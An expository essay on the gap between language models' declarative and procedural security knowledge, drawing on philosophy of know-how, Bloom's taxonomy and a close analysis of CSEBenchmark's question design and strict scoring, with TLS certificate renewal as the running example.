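# Why language models answer factual security questions better than procedural ones, and how the difference is tested

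## Kinds of knowledge and the ways a language model is tested for them

A language model is a program, built from a very large body of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who look after computer systems use them for security work, and researchers have written many tests of how much the models know about it. In these tests, many of which cover models from 2024 and 2025, scores tend to be higher on questions about security facts and ideas than on questions about how to carry out a task with a particular tool. For example, a model may explain a safeguard very well and then give an administrator the wrong steps for switching it on.

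A website's security certificate is a small file that a server uses to prove to a visitor's browser that it really is, say, example.com. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate, which expires after a set time, so somebody has to renew it. One can ask very different questions about renewing it.

Since 15 March 2026, a public website's certificate may last at most 200 days. The limit was 398 days under the old rules, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. These limits come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate authorities and browser makers agree on. The current limit can't be worked out, so one has to know it, and that knowledge becomes outdated when the limit changes.

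Someone who had never met the question of why certificates expire when the authority can revoke bad ones could still work out much of the answer from knowing how the parts fit together. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the new limits, bases its case on the fact that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue. The longer it stays in use, the more likely it is that something has changed, such as the domain's owner. Revocation only helps if the authority acts in time, which it often doesn't, and if the browser can get the certificate's status from a third party, whereas an expiry date works without either.

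Certbot is a free program that can renew a server's certificate, but getting the new certificate to visitors may take several steps. The basic command is `certbot renew`, which, according to Certbot's *User Guide*, renews only certificates with less than a third of their lifetime left. A 200-day certificate therefore comes due with about 67 days to go. Versions before 4.0.0 waited until 30 days remained. On some set-ups the administrator has to stop the web server before the renewal and start it again afterwards. On others the server keeps running, but Simplified Guide's *How to reload Nginx after Certbot renewal* explains that the popular web server Nginx goes on using the certificate it has already opened until someone reloads it. A script that reloads Nginx whenever the renewal command reports success will also reload it when no certificate was due. Certbot's deploy hook setting runs commands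 only after an actual renewal. An answer that included all these points would still be wrong if it put the reload before the renewal.

### Factual, conceptual and procedural

The usual names for these kinds of knowledge come from education research. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) defines factual knowledge as the basic elements of a subject, its terms and specific details. The 200-day limit is an example. Conceptual knowledge covers how those elements relate and work together, including principles and models. The reasons for expiry are conceptual knowledge. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, including the criteria for deciding when to use a procedure, so the choice of a deploy hook is also procedural. The fourth kind, metacognitive knowledge, is knowledge about thinking in general and one's own thinking in particular. The largest security benchmark sorted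 by kind of knowledge uses only the first three.

Factual and conceptual knowledge together make up declarative knowledge, which is knowledge that can be stated in true sentences. The procedural gap is a model's score on declarative questions minus its score on procedural ones. A model that scored 85% on declarative questions and 70% on procedural ones would have a gap of 15 points.

These kinds of knowledge overlap. Certbot's one-third threshold is a fact, but anyone carrying out a certificate renewal may need it. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is more than knowing enough such facts. A test author can sort questions without resolving that disagreement, according to whether the answer should mainly be a single item, an explanation or a course of action.

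### Anderson's theory of skill

In cognitive psychology, the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge is closely associated with John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University, who built a theory of human skill on it. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, describes declarative knowledge as "chunks", small structures that each hold something like the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. Skill consists of if-then rules called production rules. A child adding two long numbers might use a rule such as "if the goal is to work on the tens column, then fetch the sum of its two digits and set the goal of writing it down". A rule can fire only when the contents of declarative memory meet its condition, so on this theory skill uses facts rather than replacing them.

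Anderson thought that expertise consists of a great many such rules. His group's simulation of people learning to write recursive programs (programs that solve a problem by calling themselves on a smaller version of it) had about 500 rules. The group also built tutoring software that tracked students rule by rule, and found that students' use of each rule improved gradually with practice.

*Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) summarises Anderson's 1982 account of how facts turn into rules. A beginner holds the instructions for a task as facts, and has to recall and interpret each one. This is slow, and it fails whenever the right fact doesn't come to mind. With practice, the facts become part of the rules. The paper's own example is a simulated air traffic control task. To land a plane, the beginner remembers to look at a list called Hold Level 1, then remembers that the list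 is at the bottom left of the screen, then looks there. Practice replaces these steps with a single rule, which is to look at the bottom left when landing a plane.

Anderson later gave up the original mechanism. Evidence for it was thin, and simulations that used it learned faulty rules that sent them into endless loops. In later versions of the theory, practice still turns facts into skill, but by different mechanisms. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) proposed that people first solve a problem by copying a worked example of a similar one, and after enough repetitions they have a general rule and stop consulting the example. Taatgen and Lee describe a mechanism that merges two rules that fire one after the other into a single, more specialised rule.

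This is a theory about people, and it carries over to language models only loosely. A model has no separate store for rules unless someone builds one, and it can answer procedural questions without one. Test authors call a question procedural because of the kind of answer it requires, which doesn't establish that the model uses a different mechanism to answer it.

### Bloom's taxonomy and its two dimensions

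The finer division into factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge comes from exam-setting. In 1956 a group of American measurement specialists under Benjamin Bloom published a classification of what teachers want students to learn, so that universities could share exam questions. It had six categories running from simple to complex, and the lowest, Knowledge, was an awkward mixture. Krathwohl, who worked on both the original and its revision, explains that it covered both certain kinds of subject matter and the act of recalling them.

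The 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy, by Lorin Anderson, Krathwohl and others, separated kinds of knowledge from the mental operations performed on them. In the teaching aim "remember the law of supply and demand", the noun phrase names the knowledge and the verb names the operation. The revised taxonomy is a grid, with the kinds of knowledge along one side and six operations along the other: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. Any kind of knowledge can be paired with any operation, and Iowa State University's *Bloom's Revised Taxonomy Model* gives an example of every pairing.

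"Procedural" is therefore a label for the noun and "apply" a label for the verb. People easily confuse them because the taxonomy defines applying as carrying out or using a procedure. But an administrator can also remember the renewal steps by listing them, understand them well enough to say why the reload comes last, or evaluate them, for example by judging whether a colleague's script will work. The administrator applies the procedure only when renewing a certificate.

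*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) sorted security tasks by operation and gave them to five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models did well at remembering, understanding and applying, and much worse at evaluating and creating. These results are not evidence for or against a procedural gap, because the operation a task involves doesn't show which kind of knowledge it requires. A reader who takes "apply" to mean "procedural" would mistake them for good evidence against the gap.

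### Where a model's answers come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they have it predict each next word fragment in an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. Those numbers hold whatever the model retains about certificate limits or Certbot's settings. In the second stage, developers adjust the same numbers further using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers and, increasingly, tasks whose results a computer can check. Training on checkable tasks most resembles practice in Anderson's sense, though not very closely.

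A trained model can answer a question from memory, from text supplied with the question, or by reasoning. Asked for the current limit on certificate lifetimes, a model trained on text from before the vote of April 2025 will most likely answer from memory and give 398 days. If the Forum's rules are pasted in with the question, it can read the correct limit of 200 days from them. Asked when a 200-day certificate is due for renewal under Certbot's rule, it can divide by three and reach a figure that it may never have seen in training. To test a model's own knowledge, testers use a closed-book test, which allows no documents, search or tools. The model can still reason during such a test, so it may have worked out a correct answer rather than remembered it. A wrong answer may not mean that the model lacks the knowledge, since Siddiq and colleagues note that rewording alone can make a model fail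 a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

### Recognising, producing and performing

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to define exactly what they want to measure and then ask whether the test measures it. For procedural knowledge, that depends heavily on the format. An item (a single question or task) can usually be written in any of three formats. Suppose a site runs on Nginx, Certbot has renewed its certificate, and visitors still get the old one.

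In a multiple-choice test, the model receives this description along with four options: reload the web server, renew again, delete the old certificate, or wait for browsers to catch up. The three wrong options are called distractors. The model only has to recognise the right one, and a computer can mark the answer without judgement, which is why the format is so common. But guessing distorts the scores. With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, which is called the chance level. If a model can answer a share *p* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses blindly at the rest, it will score *p* + (1 − *p*)/4 on average. A model that can answer 80% of the declarative questions and 60% of the procedural ones without guessing will average 85% and 70%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 15 points in the scores.

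Models also do better than random guessing without knowing the subject. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone. In the certificate item, a model might rule out "wait for browsers to catch up" because it sounds feeble, while knowing nothing about how Nginx holds a certificate.

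Without answer options, a model has to produce the answer itself, which removes the clues but makes marking harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes that a second model decide whether the free answer matches a reference answer. Marks given this way agreed with human marking better than multiple-choice results did, and better than the marks of a model without a reference answer. They also changed the rankings of several of the tested models. Matching should work well for a short answer such as "200 days". It seems less reliable for a procedure, which may have several correct versions. For example, an administrator can reload Nginx by hand or set up a deploy hook, and a marker whose reference answer includes only one of these might reject the other. The alternative is a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer must contain. For a procedure,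 the rubric must also specify which steps have to come in order.

NAAIMES advises testers to check automatic marks against human ones on a sample of answers. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine scores easily rather than what they set out to measure. In security, this would favour the 200-day question over the renewal question.

Both written formats mostly test the "remember" level of Bloom's revised taxonomy, which covers both recognising and recalling. A model that picks or writes the right renewal steps has shown that it remembers a procedure. To see whether it can apply one, testers need a hands-on test, in which the model works as an agent that takes actions through tools and sees the results. They give it a practice server and tell it to fix the certificate, and then a program connects to the server and checks which certificate it returns. Security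 testers often use a variant called a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find a hidden string that proves it did the task.

A hands-on test lets the model carry out the task, but it is a poor measure of what the model knew at the start, because the agent can open the manual on the server, or read an error message and try again. The agent can also fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. It may lose track of the task after thirty commands, or the testers may have set up the tools badly. NAAIMES leaves tests of agents to other guides for similar reasons, citing the agent's reliability, the design of the software around the model and the configuration of the test environment.

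## Whether knowing how is only knowing more facts

If knowing how to renew a certificate is just knowing enough facts about renewal, a long enough written exam could test it completely. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought no number of facts would be enough. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick that comes to mind. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to the opponent when it matters or the opponent can't see how to apply it.

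Ryle called people who disagreed with him "intellectualists", and the name is still used. They think that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge.

### Ryle's regress

The best-known argument against intellectualism, from Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), targets the view that people act intelligently only by first considering a proposition about what to do and then acting on it, as if a chef had to recite the recipe silently before cooking. But people can also consider propositions well or badly. Someone about to rescue a drowning man could think of a cooking recipe instead of anything useful. If picking the right proposition takes intelligence, then on this view it requires an earlier act of consideration, which requires another before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start to act.

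Philosophers still argue about what exactly the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version, which goes like this for an administrator reloading a web server:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it. The administrator uses knowledge of how to reload the server.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, such as "this command reloads the server".
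3. To use knowledge of a proposition, one has to contemplate the proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is also something one does. So the administrator has to know how to do that, which means knowing and contemplating another proposition, and so on without end.

People do reload servers, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejects the premise that know-how consists in knowing propositions, while intellectualists keep it and dispute the others.

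The philosopher Carl Ginet, and later Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, objected that people use know-how only in what they do on purpose. A clown who trips on purpose is using knowledge of how to trip, but a clumsy person who trips by accident isn't. With that restriction, the regress stops if people can contemplate a proposition without intending to. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light doesn't set out to contemplate the fact that the light is red. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, suggested that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious, though it is hard to see why it always would be.

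Ginet also denied that using knowledge requires contemplation. People leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the doorknob opens the door, usually without saying this to themselves. This seems to refute the version above. Some scholars think Ryle only wanted to prove Ginet's point, that knowledge can guide action without a prior act of thought.

Later versions of the argument leave out contemplation. One relies on the premise that using a fact requires knowing how to use it, but then using a skill would presumably require knowing how to use the skill, so Ryle's own view would face a regress too. A better version, from 2017, starts from the observation that people can be good or bad at applying the relevant fact, even when they don't do it on purpose. If being good at this requires know-how, and know-how is only knowledge of more facts, the regress returns.

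Intellectualists can answer that the relevant fact comes into play automatically. Anderson's production rules work this way, since nobody has to consult them. *Problems with Intellectualism*, a reply to a later book by Stanley, argues that automatic mechanisms can't end the regress in a way that accounts for skilled action. Julia Tanney similarly objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that if something simply "triggers" the right state at the right moment, its success is as mysterious as before.

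Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher supplies another fact, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More facts of the same kind won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference. One reply is that a pupil like this hasn't really understood the word "if", but that relies on a disputed theory of meaning.

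So the regress is a good argument against the idea that intelligent action always requires consulting facts first, but a weaker one against the idea that know-how is a stock of facts people use directly. The bad chess player is a bigger problem for the second idea.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

*Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) sets out the argument from grammar with which Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. Someone who knows where to see a film knows an answer to a question, for example that the Music Box Theater is showing one. Stanley and Williamson treat "knows how" in the same way. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She doesn't have to be able to describe it, and one way is enough, just as a person with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

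English grammar may be a poor guide to whether knowing how is knowing facts. The French for "Marie knows how to swim" is "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", which has no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something. Defenders of the view that knowing how is knowing facts reply that the foreign sentences can still have the same truth conditions as the English ones.

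A version of the chess player's problem arises with Hannah, who cannot ride a bike. John rides past and tells her, "This is a way for you to ride a bike." He is right and she believes him, so she now knows the fact that is supposed to amount to knowing how to ride, but she would still fall off if she tried.

Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". People can grasp the same fact in different ways. Suppose John sees a man with burning trousers through what he takes to be a window but is actually a mirror. He believes that man's trousers are on fire but not that his own are, although he is the man he sees. Similarly, Hannah grasps the way of riding as a spectator and not yet as a rider.

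But if grasping a way of riding as a rider is just knowing how to ride, the account is circular. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the added condition can't solve the problem. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, restates the problem with football: knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way isn't always knowing how to score. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, thinks such cases seem worse than they are because people wrongly imagine factual knowledge as inherently contemplative, when it can be directly involved in action.

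Stanley also considered an answer that doesn't rely on practical modes: a learner who watches a swimmer may find out only how they could swim after training, whereas know-how requires knowing how they could swim in their present physical state. In Glick's counterexample, Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into a pool.

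The clearest account of practical grasp comes from the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can already perform and combines them. On this account, grasping swimming practically means representing it through instructions one can execute. This makes practical grasp much less mysterious, but it also means that anyone who has a practical grasp of a task has the ability to do it. The intellectualist's definition of knowing how now includes much of what Ryle wanted to keep separate from factual knowledge.

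### The instructor and the pianist

Both sides test their views on cases where a person's knowledge and ability don't seem to match. In one case, Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have won medals in international competitions, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Philosophers put this case to 190 people, and 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he can't do them. Stanley and Williamson had used a short version of the case to argue that know-how doesn't require ability, which seems to count against the view that know-how is a kind of ability.

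In 1946, Ryle held that knowing how to give advice about something differs from knowing how to do it, since an adviser also has to be able to abstract, express and impress. So although Pat knows how to teach the stunts, it doesn't follow that he knows how to do them.

Barker argues that the case doesn't even fit Stanley and Williamson's account, which requires Pat to know, of some way, that it is a way for *him* to do the stunt. If he can't do it because of severe arthritis, say, there may be no such way. He knows instead how *one* does the stunt, which is probably what the 81% had in mind. This seems right, and it explains why the case is so persuasive, because "knows how to" can mean either.

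The other case is a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident. It seems harsh to say that she no longer knows how to play the piano, though she can't play it. Ryle's side can say that she keeps a general ability and has lost only the means to use it, like a pianist without a piano. Barker's initial response on the intellectualist account is that no way of playing is now a way for her to play, so she no longer has the knowledge that the account requires. One can reply that "playing the piano" means playing it with hands, and that she still knows how to do that. Either way, she doesn't clearly have know-how without ability.

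Ability without know-how is easier to find. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever she smokes, she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds every time without knowing how she does it, so she would get full marks on a test that checks only results.

### What a question about the next step tests

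In the earlier question, Certbot has renewed a site's certificate, but visitors still get the old one. The right option, "reload the web server", completes a true sentence about what to do. Test authors would call the question procedural, but it asks for a fact about a procedure.

On Ryle's view, answering a multiple-choice question doesn't exercise the know-how it is about. Ryle wrote that people exercise know-how in what they do, and not (except incidentally) in "saying 'Yes'" to propositions that other people put forward, and that last phrase fairly describes taking a multiple-choice test. On the rival view, the question tests part of the know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pavese's suggestion that someone can partly know how to do something by knowing some of the propositions in the full answer. "Reload the server after the renewal" is one such proposition. The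 question doesn't test the others, or whether the model grasps any of them practically.

Written questions are useful on either view. Ryle thought nobody could be a good surgeon while knowing little or no medical science, even though surgery takes more than that. Similarly, a model that gets the facts about renewal wrong will probably be bad at renewal. And sometimes an administrator only wants advice, just as someone might only want skiing lessons from Pat, in which case giving a written answer is the task itself.

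It helps to keep apart four things that a test may show.

| What the model does | In the certificate task | What it may still fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a correct step | Picks "reload the web server" from four options | Think of reloading without the options |
| Recalls a step | Writes "reload the web server" when asked what comes next | Put the reload in the right place in a full plan |
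| Orders the whole | Writes out all the steps, with the reload after the renewal | Notice that a command has failed and change the plan |
| Carries it out | Renews the certificate on a practice server so that visitors get the new one | Repeat the success on a server with a different set-up |

Someone can know how to do a task without being able to state the rules or steps. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching games and having his illegal moves rejected. He plays correctly but can't state the rules. Similarly, an agent could fix a server by trying things and reading the error messages, even if it couldn't have written the plan beforehand.

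A single success doesn't prove much. Ryle says that to tell whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck, we look at the soldier's other shots, including those taken when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and at the advice the soldier gives a neighbour. The equivalent for a model would be to test it on several servers with different set-ups and also ask it some questions. Ryle counted good explanations as evidence of skill, as long as they weren't the only evidence.

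The philosophers' examples exaggerate the difference between describing an action and doing it. Describing a swimming stroke is very different from swimming, but a model renews a certificate by writing commands, and it may write the same command whether it is advising someone or acting. Acting mostly adds the need to choose the moment, read the result and respond to it. It also requires a connection to a server. A model without one is like the pianist after her accident, and testers could learn nothing about what it knows from its failure to renew a certificate.

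### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what must happen inside a language model for it to know something, and argues that models can have tacit knowledge. The term often refers to the skill of a craftsman who does a job very well but can't explain how. Budding uses it in a narrower sense, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990.

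Davies's tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up in a store. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs happen to fit. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to the rule "pointy ears mean cat" while relying on the shape of the pupils. A system with tacit knowledge stores no rule that a programmer could read, but some structure inside it implements the rule.

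Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with sentences about the Eiffel Tower. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, the system must use a common mechanism to produce the answer "Paris" for all the sentences that depend on the tower being in Paris, rather than a separately memorised route for each. Third, those sentences must share some property that causes the system to use that mechanism.

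Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations failed the last condition. Such a network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical property. Budding relaxes the condition. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and Budding thinks this closeness is enough for a model to process similar sentences the same way.

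In a 2022 experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a small part of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases they hadn't edited and left unrelated facts mostly unchanged, as one would expect if the paraphrases share a mechanism.

Budding acknowledges that some edits didn't carry over and that others changed unrelated facts. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. Budding also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word. Closeness only makes a shared mechanism likely, whereas Davies wanted a property that determined it, so the case for a shared mechanism depends heavily on these imperfect experiments.

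Budding's examples are also all facts. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of how to renew a certificate, someone would have to find a common mechanism that the model uses when it handles renewals on many different servers. Test scores can't show this, because two models can give the same answers through different internal mechanisms.

### When explanation and performance come apart

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies Ryle's distinction to language models and argues that they can have either kind of knowledge without the other. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 on two tuning tasks. In each round, the model received measurements, proposed an explanation for what was limiting performance, chose a change and received the result. An action succeeded if performance improved. An explanation succeeded if the measurement it named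 changed as predicted.

In the first task, the model tuned a compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions. It saw only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. Its actions succeeded 72% of the time and its explanations 41%. On one program, it proposed a change to reduce failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, but the rate of failed lookups barely changed.

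In the second task, the model adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network and could see directly how training was going. Its explanations succeeded 90% of the time and its actions 60%. At one point it correctly identified a change of training method as the cause of unstable training, but its remedy made the network's error measure about 52% worse.

Chacón Sartori reads the compiler result as "knowing how" without "knowing that", and the other result as the reverse, but accepts that two tasks can't show how common either pattern is. The tasks also differ in how many changes are available and probably in how much good advice about them the training text contains. The scoring is rough because a measurement can move as predicted for an unrelated reason. The 72% also looks fragile. In a separate check on the compiler programs, which varied how many past rounds the model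 could see, actions succeeded on average only 33% of the time with five rounds and 20% with ten.

Even if the numbers are right, they are compatible with intellectualism. Stanley and Williamson say that know-how is knowledge that something is a way to do the task, and a model can know that a change speeds up programs while being wrong about why. The training result is also compatible with this view, because a correct diagnosis doesn't include the fact that a particular remedy will work, and the model may have lacked that fact. To show that a model has the facts but lacks the know-how, an experimenter would first have to check that the model knows which remedy works, and then test whether it uses that remedy.

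## The largest security test sorted by kind of knowledge

The largest set of evidence for the procedural gap comes from CSEBenchmark, a closed-book test of 11,050 multiple-choice questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, 2025) sorted the questions into factual, conceptual and procedural ones and gave them to 12 language models, all of which did worse on the procedural questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model overall, got about 95% of the factual and conceptual questions right but 82% of the procedural ones. Some security tests have more questions but sort them in other ways.

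### Making the questions

Wang and colleagues began with three public career roadmaps, which list what people should learn to enter a field. Two are from the website roadmap.sh, one for cybersecurity experts and one for ethical hackers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The third is from an online community of hackers and programmers. The three roadmaps gave 345 topics, or "knowledge points", in seven areas: basic IT, operating systems, networking, the web, security, the cloud and programming.

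Two security practitioners labelled each point according to how an expert needs to master it. A point is factual if memorising it is enough, as with HTTP status codes such as the 404 that a web server returns for a missing page. It is conceptual if the expert has to understand the underlying principles, as with the encryption protocol SSL, and procedural if it takes hands-on practice, as with Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. A more experienced expert settled any disagreements, though the paper doesn't report how common they were. Because the labels apply to topics rather than individual questions, every question about Python, a procedural point, should count as procedural.

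For each point, the researchers chose one source text in English. They used a short description from the roadmap or a wiki for factual points, a textbook or a reputable website for conceptual points, and official documentation or a tutorial for procedural points. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then listed the topics in each text and wrote five questions per topic, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Long texts had more topics, so they produced many more questions.

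| | Factual | Conceptual | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge points | 121 | 136 | 88 |
| Questions | 660 | 2,386 | 8,004 |
| Questions per point (average) | 5 | 18 | 91 |
| Source text per point (average) | about 500 words | about 10,000 words | about 54,000 words |

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 11,468 questions. People with security expertise answered every one without seeing the source text, and a senior expert reviewed each answer that differed from GPT-4-Turbo's. This took 672 hours, about three and a half minutes per question. The reviewers found faults in 1,726 questions, or 15%. Of these, 384 had a wrong official answer, 298 had several correct options and 149 had none. The researchers repaired 1,308 questions and dropped the other 418, mostly because they had little to do with their knowledge point; only seven tested the wrong kind of knowledge.

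Two questions about the programming language C++ illustrate what "procedural" means here. One is about what to do with a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) after freeing the memory it points to. The answer is to set it to null, so that the program can't use the old address by mistake. The other is about which line of code creates a reference that can't change the object it refers to. As with the earlier question about reloading a web server, the model has to recognize a correct step but doesn't have to carry it out.

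### The scores

Six of the 12 models are enough to show the pattern. The scores are percentages, and all factual and conceptual questions count as one group in the gap.

| Model | Factual | Conceptual | Procedural | Procedural gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 94.85 | 94.84 | 81.83 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 94.24 | 94.26 | 81.37 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (2024) | 94.24 | 94.59 | 80.55 | 14.0 |
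| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 91.67 | 92.58 | 76.14 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 86.06 | 88.60 | 62.17 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | 80.00 | 78.54 | 43.09 | 35.8 |

The models did about as well on conceptual questions, which cover why things work, as on factual ones. The largest difference for any of the 12 models is 2.5 points, in favour of conceptual questions. Only the procedural scores are clearly lower. This gap is much larger for the weakest model than for the strongest, although most of that difference disappears when scores are compared as odds instead of percentage points.

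At least one model scored 90% or more on 46 of the 88 procedural points, including installing software, interpreting error messages and using everyday commands such as `cat` and `grep`, which print and search files. On another 18, the best score was between 80% and 90%. That leaves 24 procedural points on which no model reached 80%, compared with four factual points and one conceptual point. Most of the 24 involve specialist tools, such as Wireshark and the forensics program Autopsy, and Wang and colleagues think that models see too little text about such tools in training. But the 24 also include SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and common Windows commands, both of which are widely used.

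These counts are a fairer comparison than another one in the paper, which treats a score of 100% on a point as full mastery. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly has a 77% chance of getting all five right on a typical factual point, but only about a 1% chance of getting every question right on a procedural point with 91 questions. By that standard, full mastery of a procedural point is much rarer even for a model that knows both kinds equally well.

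### Twenty answers for one mark

CSEBenchmark's scoring is unusually strict. The model answers each question 20 times, five with the correct option in each of the four positions, and the question counts as correct only if all 20 answers are right. A model that always picks option A scores zero, because it is right in only one of the four arrangements. The rule doesn't rule out luck entirely, since a model can still pass a question if it picks the same wording every time and that wording happens to be correct.

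Under such a rule, a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each answer has the same probability *p* of being right and that the answers are independent of one another. The probability of 20 right answers is then *p*²⁰:

- If *p* = 99%, it is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.
- If *p* = 99.7%, it is 0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.94.

These are close to GPT-4o's actual scores on procedural and declarative questions. On this assumption, a model that gets 1 in 100 procedural questions and 3 in 1,000 declarative questions wrong would have a gap of about 12 points.

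The actual rule is more lenient, because most models had three chances. Wang and colleagues asked each question on its own, then after five worked examples, then with a request to think step by step, and kept the best result. So a model needed only one of its three sets of 20 answers to be entirely correct. If all 60 answers were independent, GPT-4o's scores would mean that about 95.9% of its single procedural answers and 97.7% of its single declarative ones were correct, which is still a difference of less than 2 points.

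But the answers certainly aren't independent. The researchers set the models to answer with little randomness, so a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer to a question, whatever the order or the prompt. Then 20 right answers are no harder to get than one, and a gap of 13 points in the scores is also a gap of 13 points in single answers. The models probably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, but the paper doesn't report the share of single answers that were right, which would show where. GPT-4o's 18% is the share of procedural questions it didn't get right every time, so an administrator who asks it one such question can't conclude that it has an 18% chance of being wrong.

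Misread answers may also account for some of the gap. The models replied in ordinary text, and another language model, xFinder, recorded which option each reply had chosen. The researchers checked 4,782 replies by hand and found that xFinder had read 92.47% of them correctly. If the mistakes fell at random, even a perfect model would have only about a 21% chance (0.9247²⁰) of 20 correct readings, and about a 50% chance of at least one flawless set in three. GPT-4o scored 95% on factual questions, so the mistakes must cluster on particular models, prompts or questions. If they cluster on procedural questions, perhaps because the options are commands that look alike, they explain part of the gap. The paper doesn't break them down by kind of question.

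Other tests are a poor guide to how much this matters. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to examine eight security benchmarks, not including CSEBenchmark. For eight of the ten models, the score changed with the method used to extract the answers. The median difference was only 1.3 points, but the largest was almost 80.

### The reasoning model that scored lower

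DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 that its developers trained to reason at length before answering. R1 scored 80.62% overall, lower than V3's 84.92%, although one might expect reasoning to help with procedures, where the model can check whether a step makes sense. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge, and that too much of it may distort what a model knows.

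That conclusion seems premature, because V3's score was the best of three results, one for each prompt. R1 always reasons step by step, so the researchers tested it with only the step-by-step prompt. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of producing a flawless set of 20 answers to a question with any one prompt. With three prompts, its chance of doing so at least once is 87.5% if the results are independent.

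R1 was 5.2 points behind V3 on procedural questions and 1.9 points behind on declarative ones. One would expect this if more of the procedural questions were borderline, so that a second and third chance helped more. Berriche and colleagues found that changing the prompting mode moved the median model's score by 7 points, which is more than R1's whole deficit. R1's gap of 16.2 points therefore isn't good evidence that reasoning widens the procedural gap or fails to narrow it.

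### Whether the subject explains the gap

The kinds of knowledge are spread unevenly over the seven areas. All the web and programming questions are procedural, and none of the cloud questions are. GPT-4o scored 97% on cloud questions and 86% on web questions, but these scores alone don't show whether the web is a harder subject or procedural questions are harder. Wang and colleagues report that the best models come close to expert level in basic IT, networking and the cloud. These three areas have the smallest shares of procedural questions, so this result largely reflects the gap between procedural and other questions.

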